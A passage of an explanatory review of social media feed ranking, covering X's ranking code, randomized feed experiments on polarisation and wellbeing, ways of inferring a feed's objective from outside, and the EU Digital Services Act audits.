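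Bier had access to data outsiders lack, and he had little reason to invent a fault in a product he used to run. His claim about the repair deserves more caution, since he gave no figures and didn't define ragebait. In the code that X published in August, the bonus for mutual followers adds 15 points to the weight of a reply, which only quadruples it. This kind of boost works only by moving friends' posts above strangers' provocative posts, whose scores it doesn't lower.

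The boost apparently brought back some familiar accounts. In *twitter thoughts for you*, the share of followed accounts rose from 27% to 37% after the change. That count covers only one person's feed and doesn't measure anger. Repeating Epstein and colleagues' study would be a better test. If the reply predictor caused the mismatch and X has fixed it, the negative correlation for Democrats should have shrunk.

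### Feeds sorted by values that users choose

If engagement is a poor guide to people's values, a feed could use their stated values instead. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built such a feed for X. GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expresses each of Schwartz's 19 values. The user gives every value a weight between −1 and 1, and the software ranks posts by the weighted sum of their scores. For a user who sets caring to 1 and achievement to −0.5, a post about a neighbour's fundraising run might score 5 for caring and 4 for achievement, for a total of 3. An appeal for blood donors that scored 4 for caring and 0 for achievement would total 4 and rank higher.

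In the first experiment, 141 people saw two versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's order and one sorted by a value that a questionnaire had identified as important to them. They correctly identified the value-sorted feed in 76% of trials. Over four trials with different values, 37% made no mistakes, compared with the 6% expected from guessing. Accuracy ranged by value from 100% for protecting nature to 47% for avoiding upsetting others, which is no better than chance.

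In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Their success rate at recognising the resulting feeds fell from 72.6% with one value to 61.5% with several, according to the project page by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues. The new order had almost nothing in common with X's. A post that ranked above another in X's order had only about a 53% chance of also ranking above it in the value-sorted order.

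This shows that the method works technically and that people can see its effects. But participants had to say which feed reflected a value, and someone can recognise that a feed is full of posts about humility without wanting to read it every morning. The two orders were almost unrelated, but a random order would have given almost the same result, so this doesn't show that X's ranking opposes people's values. All the posts also came from "For You", so the sliders could move only posts that X's ranking had already selected.

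### Interests, recommendations and clicks in a news app

The audits of Twitter and X worked from outside the company. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) uses a mobile news app's internal records from the first half of 2026, including 1,583 user profiles and 17,512 clicks. The app asks users which categories of news interest them, so Park could compare the categories they chose, the articles the app recommended and the articles they opened.

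For 77% of users, the category they opened most was among those they had chosen. Much of this agreement arises because many people choose the same popular categories. When Park matched each person's clicks with somebody else's stated interests, the figure was still 62%.

The overlap was much smaller beyond the favourite category. For example, a reader might choose politics, sport and science, but mostly open articles on politics, crime and the weather. The favourite matches, but only one of the five categories appears on both lists, an overlap of 0.2, which was the median in Park's data. The reader may have found crime stories hard to resist, or may have read about the weather because there was a storm that month.

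Only 11.3% of the articles people opened were on their personal list for that day. Lists filled at random from everything the app recommended to anyone that day would have contained 9.1%. About two-thirds of clicks came from the app's headline sections. Most clicks therefore can't be treated as responses to the personal list. Even the 11.3% may include articles that people opened before the app recommended them, because the records don't include the order of events within a day.

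Park also shows how easily an audit can mistake a lack of data for narrow tastes. The largest category made up 37% of recommendations but 69% of clicks. That gap may partly reflect how few articles people opened, since someone who opens two articles can't cover more than two categories, however broad their interests. When Park compared equal numbers of recommendations and clicks, the gap in variety almost vanished by one measure for users with at least ten clicks. By another measure, clicks were still somewhat more concentrated than recommendations.

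The records can show how far stated interests, recommendations and clicks agree and where they differ, but not whether people finished an article or were glad they read it.

### How far to trust the answers

In all these comparisons, people may be describing the reader they would like to be. Many of us would tell a researcher that we want balanced reporting, then click on celebrity gossip. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce the pressure to give respectable answers by asking participants to design a feed for an invented person. Participants chose more reliable sources than those in a feed built for engagement, and rated the result as more satisfying. But people can easily choose serious news for someone else that they wouldn't read themselves.

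An aspiration can still be a good guide to what benefits people. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, a 2023 experiment, compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences and enjoyed them more. With those based on their ideal preferences, they felt their time was better spent and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. Neither set of preferences is obviously the true one, and an operator that measured only enjoyment would pick different recommendations from one that asked about time well spent.

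Honest answers can also be too vague to show which posts a person wants. Two people may both put tolerance first, but one may want uplifting stories while the other wants to know about every act of intolerance in town. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research on people who want to see misinformation so that they can discuss it with friends and relatives who have seen it. Questions about individual posts avoid this problem, but no one will answer them for every post, so the software has to predict the other answers.

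People may also sincerely want a feed that favours their own side. When Milli and colleagues sorted posts by people's answers, the resulting feed did favour the user's side. In the Facebook audit that Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe, by contrast, favouritism towards one's own ethnic or religious group appeared in quick reactions but not in considered choices. Milli and colleagues suggest that political favouritism may be partly deliberate. If so, asking people to reflect won't remove it. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds sorted by values could become "value echo chambers", although he guessed that many people care about seeing a range of views.

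One way to check stated preferences is to see whether they predict what people do later. Milli and colleagues report that a workshop of 18 experts, covering seven large platforms, agreed that adding survey answers about individual posts to a ranking can make users more likely to keep coming back. That would be hard to explain if people were only giving respectable answers. But the platforms' rankings still relied mainly on engagement, so their experience doesn't show what would happen if the survey answers decided the order.

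## Experiments that change the feed

An audit can show that a person's ranked feed is angrier than her newest-first feed, but not how the anger affects her or how she would behave with a different feed. Comparing people who chose different feeds doesn't show this either. Among American X users surveyed in 2023, about a quarter had left the ranked "For You" feed for the newest-first "Following" feed. They were older and better educated than the rest and used X more for hard news, and any of these traits could explain a difference in politics or mood between the two groups.

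Random assignment solves this problem. If a coin toss decides which feed each person gets, the groups will be alike on average in everything else, including traits nobody measured. Any later difference too large to be explained by chance must then come from the feed. Researchers who also record engagement can see whether it moves with users' interests or against them, as it does when a change raises viewing time but makes people unhappier.

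Most of these experiments focus on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. It matters to society, but few people use Facebook to feel warmer towards the other party. Enjoyment, mood and mental health are closer to users' purposes.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Academics working with Meta ran the first large experiments during the 2020 US election and published them in 2023. In one, they gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a newest-first feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) write in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that this substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Removing reshared posts and showing fewer posts from like-minded sources also left attitudes unchanged.

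Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that the control group did not see Facebook's usual feed, because the emergency measures Meta introduced against misinformation around the election had temporarily changed the ranking. For example, if the usual ranking showed people four points more misinformation than newest-first order, and the emergency measures removed three of those points, the experiment would compare two feeds that differed by only one point.

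The comparison between the two feeds that people saw is still valid. But it is weaker evidence about Facebook in an ordinary month, and it does not measure how the ranking had affected these users in earlier years.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested the effects of switching between X's ranked and newest-first feeds in both directions, without the company's involvement. In the summer of 2023, they asked active American users which feed they had been using, then randomly assigned each of them to one of the two for about seven weeks. They paid people to stay on the assigned feed, and 85% said they had done so always or most of the time. The main sample has 4,965 people.

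| | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| People who started on the other feed, including those assigned to stay there | 1,206 | 3,759 |
| Engagement | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD (not significant) |
| Share following any conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | no change | no change |

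In a line of 100 people ordered from most liberal to most conservative, an effect of 0.12 SD would move someone from the middle to about 55th place. Among people who had used the newest-first feed, 19.6% of those who stayed on it called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 25.2% of those who switched to the ranked feed. The change came mostly from Republicans and independents.

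Switching the ranking off did not produce the opposite change. Three times as many people took part in that half of the experiment, so a shortage of data can't explain the result. Gauthier and colleagues point to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed showed more posts by political activists and cut the share of posts from news organisations from 27% to 11%. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their newest-first feeds.

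Suppose Carla follows 40 accounts that each post twice a day. Through the ranked feed, she finds and follows four activists who each post ten times a day. If she returns to newest-first order, the activists will supply 40 of the 120 daily posts in her feed. Gauthier and colleagues found this effect in the newest-first feeds they collected. Conservative accounts' share of posts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the ranking on than for people who had not.

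This would explain why the Meta experiment found no political effect, since its participants kept the friends and pages they had added while their feeds were ranked. It also fits a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook altogether reduced polarisation, because people who leave stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow.

But nobody in the X experiment had the ranking switched on and then off, so Gauthier and colleagues inferred persistence by comparing different people. People who had chosen newest-first order may react differently to the ranking from those who hadn't. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could contribute to it. A stronger test would switch the ranking on for all participants for seven weeks, then switch it off for a randomly chosen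 half.

The ranking raised engagement with no detectable change in wellbeing, and it moved some users' opinions in a direction they had not asked for. That shift may have been unintended. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promotes engaging political posts, which happened to be more conservative at the time. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the newest-first feed. This supports his explanation, but the experiment can't rule out a deliberate preference for conservative posts.

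### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching between two whole feeds changes many things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed only the position of hostile political posts. The study, which *Science* published in November 2025, used a browser extension that intercepted X's "For You" feed before it reached the user's screen. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and classified a post as hostile if it expressed at least four.

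The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024. The experiment lasted ten days, and the extension changed the feeds only in the last seven. In one trial, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group. In a parallel trial, with 529 people, it added more hostile posts to the feeds of another group.

The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) reports that the first group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group and ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100. The second group saw 23% more and ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, but the results support each other because the two groups' feelings moved in opposite directions.

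Short surveys inside the feed also asked about emotions. Anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 when hostile posts moved down and rose by about 5 when extra ones appeared. Sadness followed the same pattern. The differences had disappeared in the survey after the experiment, so the effect probably didn't last much longer than the scrolling. Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. A feed can therefore make people angrier without their realising that the feed is the cause, so they can hardly choose a calmer one.

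The preprint found no significant change in engagement, but reports on the published version describe a small drop. According to The Decoder, people with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes, although ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* adds that they engaged with a slightly larger share of the posts they saw. With a few hundred people in each group, the study could easily miss a 1% or 2% drop in engagement, which an operator would care about.

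### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended this method to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' own rankings or to one of five alternatives:

- The first moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
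- The second did the same but also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- The third replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
- The fourth replaced them with political posts that a language model expected average members of both parties to find valuable.
- The fifth added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

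The team had committed in advance to analysing the five together. Compared with the control group, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD, which would move a person from 50th place out of 100 to about 51st. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues note that this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the change would undo about two and a half years of growth.

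They compare this with Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 degrees, but that figure covers only warmth towards the other party. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, part of the gap closed because people felt cooler towards their own party.

The result is also statistically fragile. If there were no real effects, testing ten independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one false positive 40% of the time. But three outcomes passed the threshold, and the estimated effects on polarisation had the same sign under all five rankings, so chance is a less likely explanation.

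With the alternative rankings, people spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.20 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's paper, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, says the reason for the difference is unknown. If X had already been showing people the feed that kept them longest, the alternative rankings should have reduced time there too. But X ranks by a weighted sum of predicted actions, and a feed can score lower on that sum while keeping people longer. The increase therefore suggests that X wasn't maximising time, but not that it was failing to maximise its coded objective.

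The new feeds slightly lowered participants' ratings of their recent experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD, and didn't change their general wellbeing. The largest declines came from adding news (0.068 SD) and from posts that challenged stereotypes (0.064 SD). Adding news also reduced polarisation between the parties by 0.044 SD. The ranking that both promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones reduced polarisation by a similar amount (0.042 SD), with no significant decline in users' experience.

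The team had little chance to improve its feeds through user testing, whereas the platforms had refined theirs for years, so some of the decline may be due to unpolished software. But the two feeds with the largest declines also showed people content from accounts they didn't follow, sometimes in place of posts they may have valued.

### Building the feed on Bluesky

A browser extension can only alter what a platform sends. Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, lets outsiders build complete feeds that its users can install. William Brady and colleagues used this feature for an eight-week experiment around the 2024 election, published in *Nature* in 2026. They randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds, which showed the newest posts first, ranked posts by predicted engagement, or ranked them to reduce the influence of the most extreme users.

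According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), the engagement ranking showed people about 37% more moral outrage than newest-first order before the election and nearly 80% more afterwards. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that the ranking also showed them 57% more political posts after the election. People with this feed came to believe that others in their network disliked the other party more than they actually did.

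The redesigned feed contained less outrage and fewer toxic posts than the engagement ranking. Kellogg Insight attributes this to reducing the prominence of the most extreme accounts, without judging content. But Northwestern University says that the algorithm also made toxic posts less likely to appear, in which case some of the reduction was built into the design. After the election, people also enjoyed Bluesky more with the redesigned feed than with the engagement ranking. This result is more informative because the researchers did not select posts for enjoyment.

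A few people can determine what everyone sees in a feed ranked by engagement. According to an online summary of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady and colleagues), only 13.6% of participants ever engaged with toxic posts, and the most active 5% produced three-quarters of that engagement. If the software treats that engagement as a sign of what people in general want, it will show toxic posts to many users who never engage with them.

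The experiment is weaker evidence that a platform could switch to the redesigned feed without losing engagement. The engagement ranking did not significantly change how much participants posted, liked or shared, so there was little extra engagement to lose. On X, switching the ranking on did raise engagement. The researchers' imitation may have been less effective than a commercial system trained on far more data.

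### When hiding toxic posts makes people feel worse

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the University of Warwick, found that hiding toxic posts worsened users' mental health. A browser extension hid posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit that a classifier predicted at least a third of readers would consider toxic. After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 SD higher among people with the filter than in the control group. The share with at least moderate symptoms on one of the two scales was 12 percentage points higher.

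Hiding a similar amount of content at random from some people in the control group had no detectable effect on their mental health, so the harm seems to come from losing toxic posts rather than from gaps in the feed. The harm appeared both during the 2024 election campaign and in a second wave in 2025, and symptoms were still higher after twelve weeks.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter cut people off from others. Someone may dislike a cousin's rant about a local school but still want to know what the family is arguing about. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, and the harm was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary acquaintances. People who mostly used Reddit, where communities form around topics, showed almost no change. Where the classifier could identify a side, most of the toxic political posts that the extension removed came from the user's own side.

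The finding needs replication. Only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled are in the main analysis, although the filter doesn't appear to have affected who dropped out. The effect is also surprisingly large compared with the effect of leaving a platform. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who left Facebook for six weeks before the 2020 election improved by only 0.060 SD on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with people who left for one week. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.041 SD.

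These results can both be true. Leaving a platform removes everything harmful about it, such as unflattering comparisons with other people's lives, and everything useful. A filter for toxic posts leaves the comparisons in place but may remove some contact with other people. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge is harder to reconcile with the Warwick result, because it also demoted toxic posts for some users and found no effect on wellbeing. However, it used different questions, and users could still see the posts it moved down the feed.

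An earlier experiment studied engagement, which the Warwick experiment did not. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Stalinski and three co-authors hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Participants spent less time there, saw fewer advertisements and spent more time on other platforms. They also wrote less toxic content. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxic posts hold attention partly by arousing curiosity.

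### Engagement and outcomes side by side

The table compares the main results. A dash marks an outcome outside a study's main focus.

| Study | What changed | Engagement | Attitudes | Wellbeing or experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta studies, 2020 | Newest-first order replaced the ranking | Fell | No detectable change | – |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's ranking switched on | Rose | More conservative on policy and news; polarisation unchanged | No detectable change |
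| Gauthier and colleagues | X's ranking switched off | No significant change | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts on X | Slightly less time and fewer likes | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party | Less anger and sadness while scrolling |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings, analysed together | Less time on Facebook and Reddit, more on X | Polarisation down 0.027 SD | Wellbeing unchanged; experience slightly worse |
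| Brady and colleagues | Less influence for extreme users, compared with engagement ranking | No significant change | No significant change in animosity | More enjoyment after the election |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | Toxic posts hidden | – | – | Anxiety and depression up 0.15 SD |
| Stalinski and co-authors | Toxic posts hidden | Fell | – | – |

Political attitudes moved little in these experiments, which people who blame feeds for political hatred have to explain. Removing nine-tenths of the hostile posts from people's X feeds raised their warmth toward political opponents by two degrees on a 100-degree scale, and replacing the whole ranking on Facebook had no measurable effect. The asymmetry on X suggests that feeds may have done more damage over fifteen years than an experiment can undo in a few weeks, but these experiments can't show how much.

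Lower engagement doesn't show that a feed has become better for its users, either. As in the two-selves model, shorter sessions can mean that the feed contains less that tempts people or less that they value. Adding news to people's feeds reduced the time they spent on Facebook and made their experience slightly worse, which looks more like a loss of value than a drop in temptation.

The evidence also casts doubt on operators' common argument that they must rank by engagement to keep users happy. People on Bluesky preferred a feed that gave less weight to the most provocative accounts, and the rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced time on Facebook by only 22 seconds per person per day. An operator would reply that small losses add up, since 22 seconds from each of a billion users comes to about six million hours a day. That is a fair reply, but small reductions in hostility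 also add up across that many users.

The toxicity experiments show most clearly why engagement and outcomes need separate measurement. Hiding toxic posts reduced engagement in one experiment and worsened mental health in another. If both findings hold for the same users, the time they spent with toxic posts partly reflected something they needed, and engagement was a better guide to outcomes than critics would expect. But Piccardi and colleagues' participants were less angry without hostile political posts. Toxicity and political hostility overlap but aren't the same, so a platform might do well to treat a stranger's attack on the other party differently from a friend's bad-tempered comment.

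### What a trial on individuals leaves out

Most of the recent experiments used desktop browser extensions, which can't change a feed in a phone app. Stray and colleagues therefore recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media browsing on a desktop computer. For someone who did 40% of their browsing there, the new ranking affected less than half of what they saw. If effects grow in proportion to exposure, covering the phone as well would make the effect on that person 2.5 times as large. A polarisation effect of 0.027 SD would then be about 0.07 SD, which is still small.

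Experiments that use browser extensions also lose participants. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the final survey. The new rankings did not make people more likely to drop out, so the comparison between groups should be sound. But those who remained may differ from ordinary users, most of whom would never install such software.

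The experiments are also limited by their length. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. Their own experiment ran for six months, while the others lasted between ten days and about three months. Short experiments can capture temporary reactions and miss slow ones, such as the gradual replacement of the accounts a person follows.

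The most serious limit is that each experiment changed the feeds of only a few thousand people. Participants saw a different selection of posts, but their friends wrote and shared the same things as before. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect, because less polarised people share less polarising material. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) makes a similar point about how producers adapt, which an experiment on individual users can't capture.

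Suppose an experiment tests a new ranking that hides half of all hostile political posts from one user. If every user got the ranking, producers might find hostility less rewarding and write half as much of it, and the user would then see about half as many hostile posts as in the experiment. Producers might also find another way to provoke people that the classifier doesn't recognise, as some did when Facebook began to reward comments. The experiment can't show which would happen, so the larger effect that Stray and colleagues expect is plausible but untested.

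Even the direction of an effect on engagement can depend on when researchers measure it. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a switch to newest-first order for all users. Retweets fell by 1.5 per user on average but rose in about a third of the months. The simulation treats people as followers of an account if they retweeted it in the previous month, which is a crude substitute for real follower lists. Still, the variation is a reason for caution about a seven-week experiment, which might run at a time when the effect differs from the average.

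Researchers have few ways around these limits. Platforms increasingly restrict outsiders' access. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) notes that the variety of real content is hard to reproduce on mock platforms, which researchers can control completely. In *Open Platform Field Experiments*, Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) argue that open networks such as Bluesky are a better option, because researchers can change the recommender, the moderation or the app while people use the service normally.

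Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are now building open-source ranking software for Bluesky and related apps. If researchers randomly assigned different feeds to whole communities, they could also observe how people's friends and the accounts they follow respond. Bluesky's users lean left, though, and many content producers also post on larger platforms, where the old incentives would still apply.

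## Inferring the objective from outputs, and what mandatory audits add

Most people who want to know what a feed maximises can see only its results. Even X, which has published its code, withholds the records that would show how much each weight matters in practice. An outsider therefore has to infer the objective from the order of the posts. The invented posts A and B show how much can be learned this way.

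The two posts tie when a reply is worth 7/3 likes, so if B appears above A, a reply must be worth more than that. But B would also come first if a reply were worth 3 likes or 300. Other pairs of posts tie at other weights, so checking their order can narrow the range.

| Two posts (chance of a like, chance of a reply) | They tie if a reply is worth | Ranked first | Possible worth of a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
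| A (0.10, 0.01) and B (0.03, 0.04) | 7/3 likes | B | More than 7/3 likes |
| C (0.10, 0.02) and D (0.02, 0.03) | 8 likes | C | Between 7/3 and 8 likes |
| E (0.08, 0.01) and F (0.03, 0.02) | 5 likes | F | Between 5 and 8 likes |

A fourth pair that ties at 20 likes would add nothing, and an outsider can't choose which posts turn up together.

Comparing any number of pairs can't reveal the scale of the weights. Weights of 1 for a like and 6 for a reply produce the same order as weights of 10 and 60. So a platform that gives replies a weight of 60 doesn't necessarily favour them more than one that gives them a weight of 6.

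Orderings also can't reveal the separate weights of actions that always occur together. Suppose everyone who replies to a post first opens the thread below it, and nobody opens a thread for any other reason. A weight of 6 for replying and 0 for opening then gives the same feed as 1 for replying and 5 for opening. If people started opening threads just to read them, the feeds would differ, because only the second set of weights would promote posts for being opened.

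In practice the outsider doesn't know the probabilities either. She can see how many people liked or replied to a post, but not what the model predicted for one user. If the model gave B a 6% chance of a reply instead of 4%, the posts would tie when a reply was worth 1.4 likes, and her lower limit of 7/3 would be wrong. B might also come first for a reason unrelated to replies, such as a rule that marks down A because its author has just appeared in the feed.

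### Many objectives fit the same feed

Machine learning researchers study the general problem of inferring an objective from behaviour, which they call inverse reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that any behaviour fits an objective that values every outcome equally, because no other action could have done better. Researchers have to add assumptions to exclude such useless answers, and their conclusions depend partly on those assumptions.

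With feeds, the rival explanations are more plausible. If quarrels bring replies, long visits and advertising views, we would expect software that maximises any of the three to produce a feed full of quarrels. To tell which one it maximises, an observer needs posts that serve one aim and not the others. A documentary that holds people for forty minutes but draws no replies should rank high if the software maximises time spent and low if it maximises replies.

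The results also don't show which part of the software produced them. *FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt a film recommender in which nine methods search for candidates. The software merges their lists, and another model ranks the films that remain. *Mary Poppins* was missing from one user's top ten because the ranking model put it 15th, although seven of the nine methods had found it.

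The researchers tested whether one of the other two methods, which had never suggested *Mary Poppins*, had helped to keep it out. Switching off that method alone changed nothing, and switching off three others still left the film out. When all four were off, *Mary Poppins* rose to sixth. The method had been supporting rival films that took the available places.

In tests on three sets of real user histories, switching off one part at a time found at most 7.45% of the cases where a part was responsible in this sense. Li and colleagues also compared versions of the recommender whose results differed in fewer than 3% of cases. Even when two versions left out the same item, different parts were often responsible, so systems can show people almost the same results for different reasons.

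This kind of test requires control of the software. Nine methods that can each be on or off give 512 combinations, and thirty give more than a billion. Li and colleagues could run every combination on their rebuilt system, but they don't claim that anyone could do so on a large working platform.

### Accounts with invented users

Outsiders can at least control the software's inputs. They register test accounts, program them to behave in a certain way and record what the platform recommends. If two accounts differ in only one respect, that difference probably explains any consistent difference between their feeds.

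For example, two groups of 50 accounts could watch every diet video to the end, with one group also pressing "not interested" after each. If a week later diet videos make up 40% of the feeds of the group that only watches and 38% of the feeds of the group that also presses the button, the button has little effect compared with viewing time. The researchers could then vary how long the accounts watch before pressing. If diet videos become rarer when accounts watch for 5 seconds and more common when they watch for 30, one press offsets somewhere between 5 and 30 seconds of viewing. The orderings of posts A and B could not provide this estimate because researchers don't choose what is compared in them.

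The result may depend on the set-up. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which account settings and session length changed the conclusions. Platform operators can also try to detect automated accounts and treat them differently. And a program that watches every video about sadness may behave like very few real users.

Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, reports that two large Amnesty International studies documented how TikTok's feed can draw children who engage with videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content. The fact that this can happen at all is strong grounds for concern, but tests with artificial accounts are poorly suited to measuring how often it happens to real children.

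Test accounts are better for checking claims that should hold for everyone. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of the explanations TikTok gives for its recommendations. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. Anyone who relied on such explanations to work out how TikTok ranks videos would have been misled.

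### Records from real users, and bots that copy them

Real users can donate their records instead. Some install a browser extension, as participants in the audits of Twitter and X did, and others download the data a platform holds about them and pass it on. Donated data reflects the tastes and habits of real people, sometimes over several years. But donors are volunteers, and their records mix what the software offered with what they chose. If 30% of the videos Omar watches on YouTube are strongly partisan, he may have searched for them or accepted whatever YouTube offered next.

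Homa Hosseinmardi and co-authors separated these two causes in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024). Several bots first watch the same videos as a real person, so that YouTube learns the same tastes from each. One bot then keeps following the person's viewing history, while the others follow simple rules, such as always playing a recommended video. The difference between the first bot and the others estimates what the person's own choices added.

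On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content than the real users had, and the difference was largest for the users who watched the most partisan content. This is good evidence against the claim that YouTube's software was pushing typical viewers towards partisan videos, at least after the changes the company made in 2019. The average could still hide a few people whom recommendations led to more partisan content. The bots also started with the users' viewing histories, which years of earlier recommendations may have shaped.

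The result covers what the software contributes to the effective objective, but not what users contribute. If Omar keeps returning to partisan videos and YouTube keeps making them easy to find, they may stay at 30% of what he watches, even though that share would fall if he let the software choose.

In a second experiment, bots with partisan histories switched to moderate videos. The recommendations beside the video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, while those on the homepage changed more slowly. YouTube's software therefore responded to a change in viewing. That doesn't help someone who wants to stop watching a type of video and can't, because her viewing doesn't show that wish. Researchers can't detect it from donated records or bots either, unless they also ask users what they want.

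### What European law requires

Laws can give outsiders access that operators would otherwise refuse. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Several of these duties are relevant to the gap between a platform's objective and its users' purposes.

| Duty | What the operator must do | What it can reveal |
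|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Explain the main factors in the ranking, and any options for changing them, in its terms and conditions | Which actions count |
| A feed without profiling | Offer at least one version that doesn't use a profile of the user | A second feed for comparison |
| Risk assessment | Examine how its design could cause systemic harm, and reduce the risk | What the operator knows and how it measures harm |
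| Independent audit | Pay an outside firm to check its compliance every year | Whether anyone has verified the operator's statements |
| Data access | Give qualified researchers data for studying systemic risks | Behaviour and exposure across many real users |

The disclosure duty doesn't cover the numerical weights. An operator could truthfully write that replies count for more than likes whether a reply is worth 2 likes or 10, but post B comes first only if a reply is worth 10. Solarova and colleagues note that the law also doesn't define some of its key terms, including the "most significant" criteria.

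The feed without profiling does not have to show the newest items first. An operator could fill it with the most-watched videos in the user's country, which would still favour whatever holds people's attention. Comparing the two feeds would then show the effect of personalisation but not the effect of ranking by engagement.

None of these duties requires a feed to serve its users' purposes. The systemic risks in the law include illegal content and threats to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors and users' wellbeing. A feed could comply even if it bored everyone, and could break the law by badly harming some users even if most enjoyed it. Enforcement can therefore reveal a divergence between a platform's objective and its users' purposes only where that divergence involves one of these risks.

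### The first audit reports

Solarova and colleagues examined the first mandatory audit reports on large social media platforms. The four reports cover YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok from August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited the first three platforms, and KPMG audited TikTok. The researchers compared how the auditors checked users' control over recommendations, the ban on profile-based advertising to minors, and the ban on using sensitive data to target advertisements.

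EY reported that it compared YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the user control options, and that the options influenced the ranking. It didn't report how large the influence was. A setting that reduced diet videos from 30 in every hundred to 29 would influence the ranking, but the user wouldn't notice.

For Facebook, EY confirmed that users could find an option and change it. The report on Instagram is nearly identical in its methods and conclusions, although people use the two platforms differently. One company runs both and may use the same controls, so the similarity doesn't prove that the auditors neglected either one. But a test of how each feed responded to its users should have produced at least some different results.

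KPMG was more open about what it didn't know. It could not establish that TikTok's options for changing recommendations had worked properly throughout the period because, it wrote, "we could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" to the recommender systems. It also gave no opinion on the general duty to protect minors, because the European Commission was already investigating that subject.

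The checks on minors' ages show how much an audit's result can depend on a definition. The law forbids advertising based on profiles when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. For Meta's platforms, EY took this to mean the age the user had stated, so a twelve-year-old who claimed to be twenty would count as an adult. EY said YouTube classified minors and adults "with reasonable accuracy", but published no error rate.

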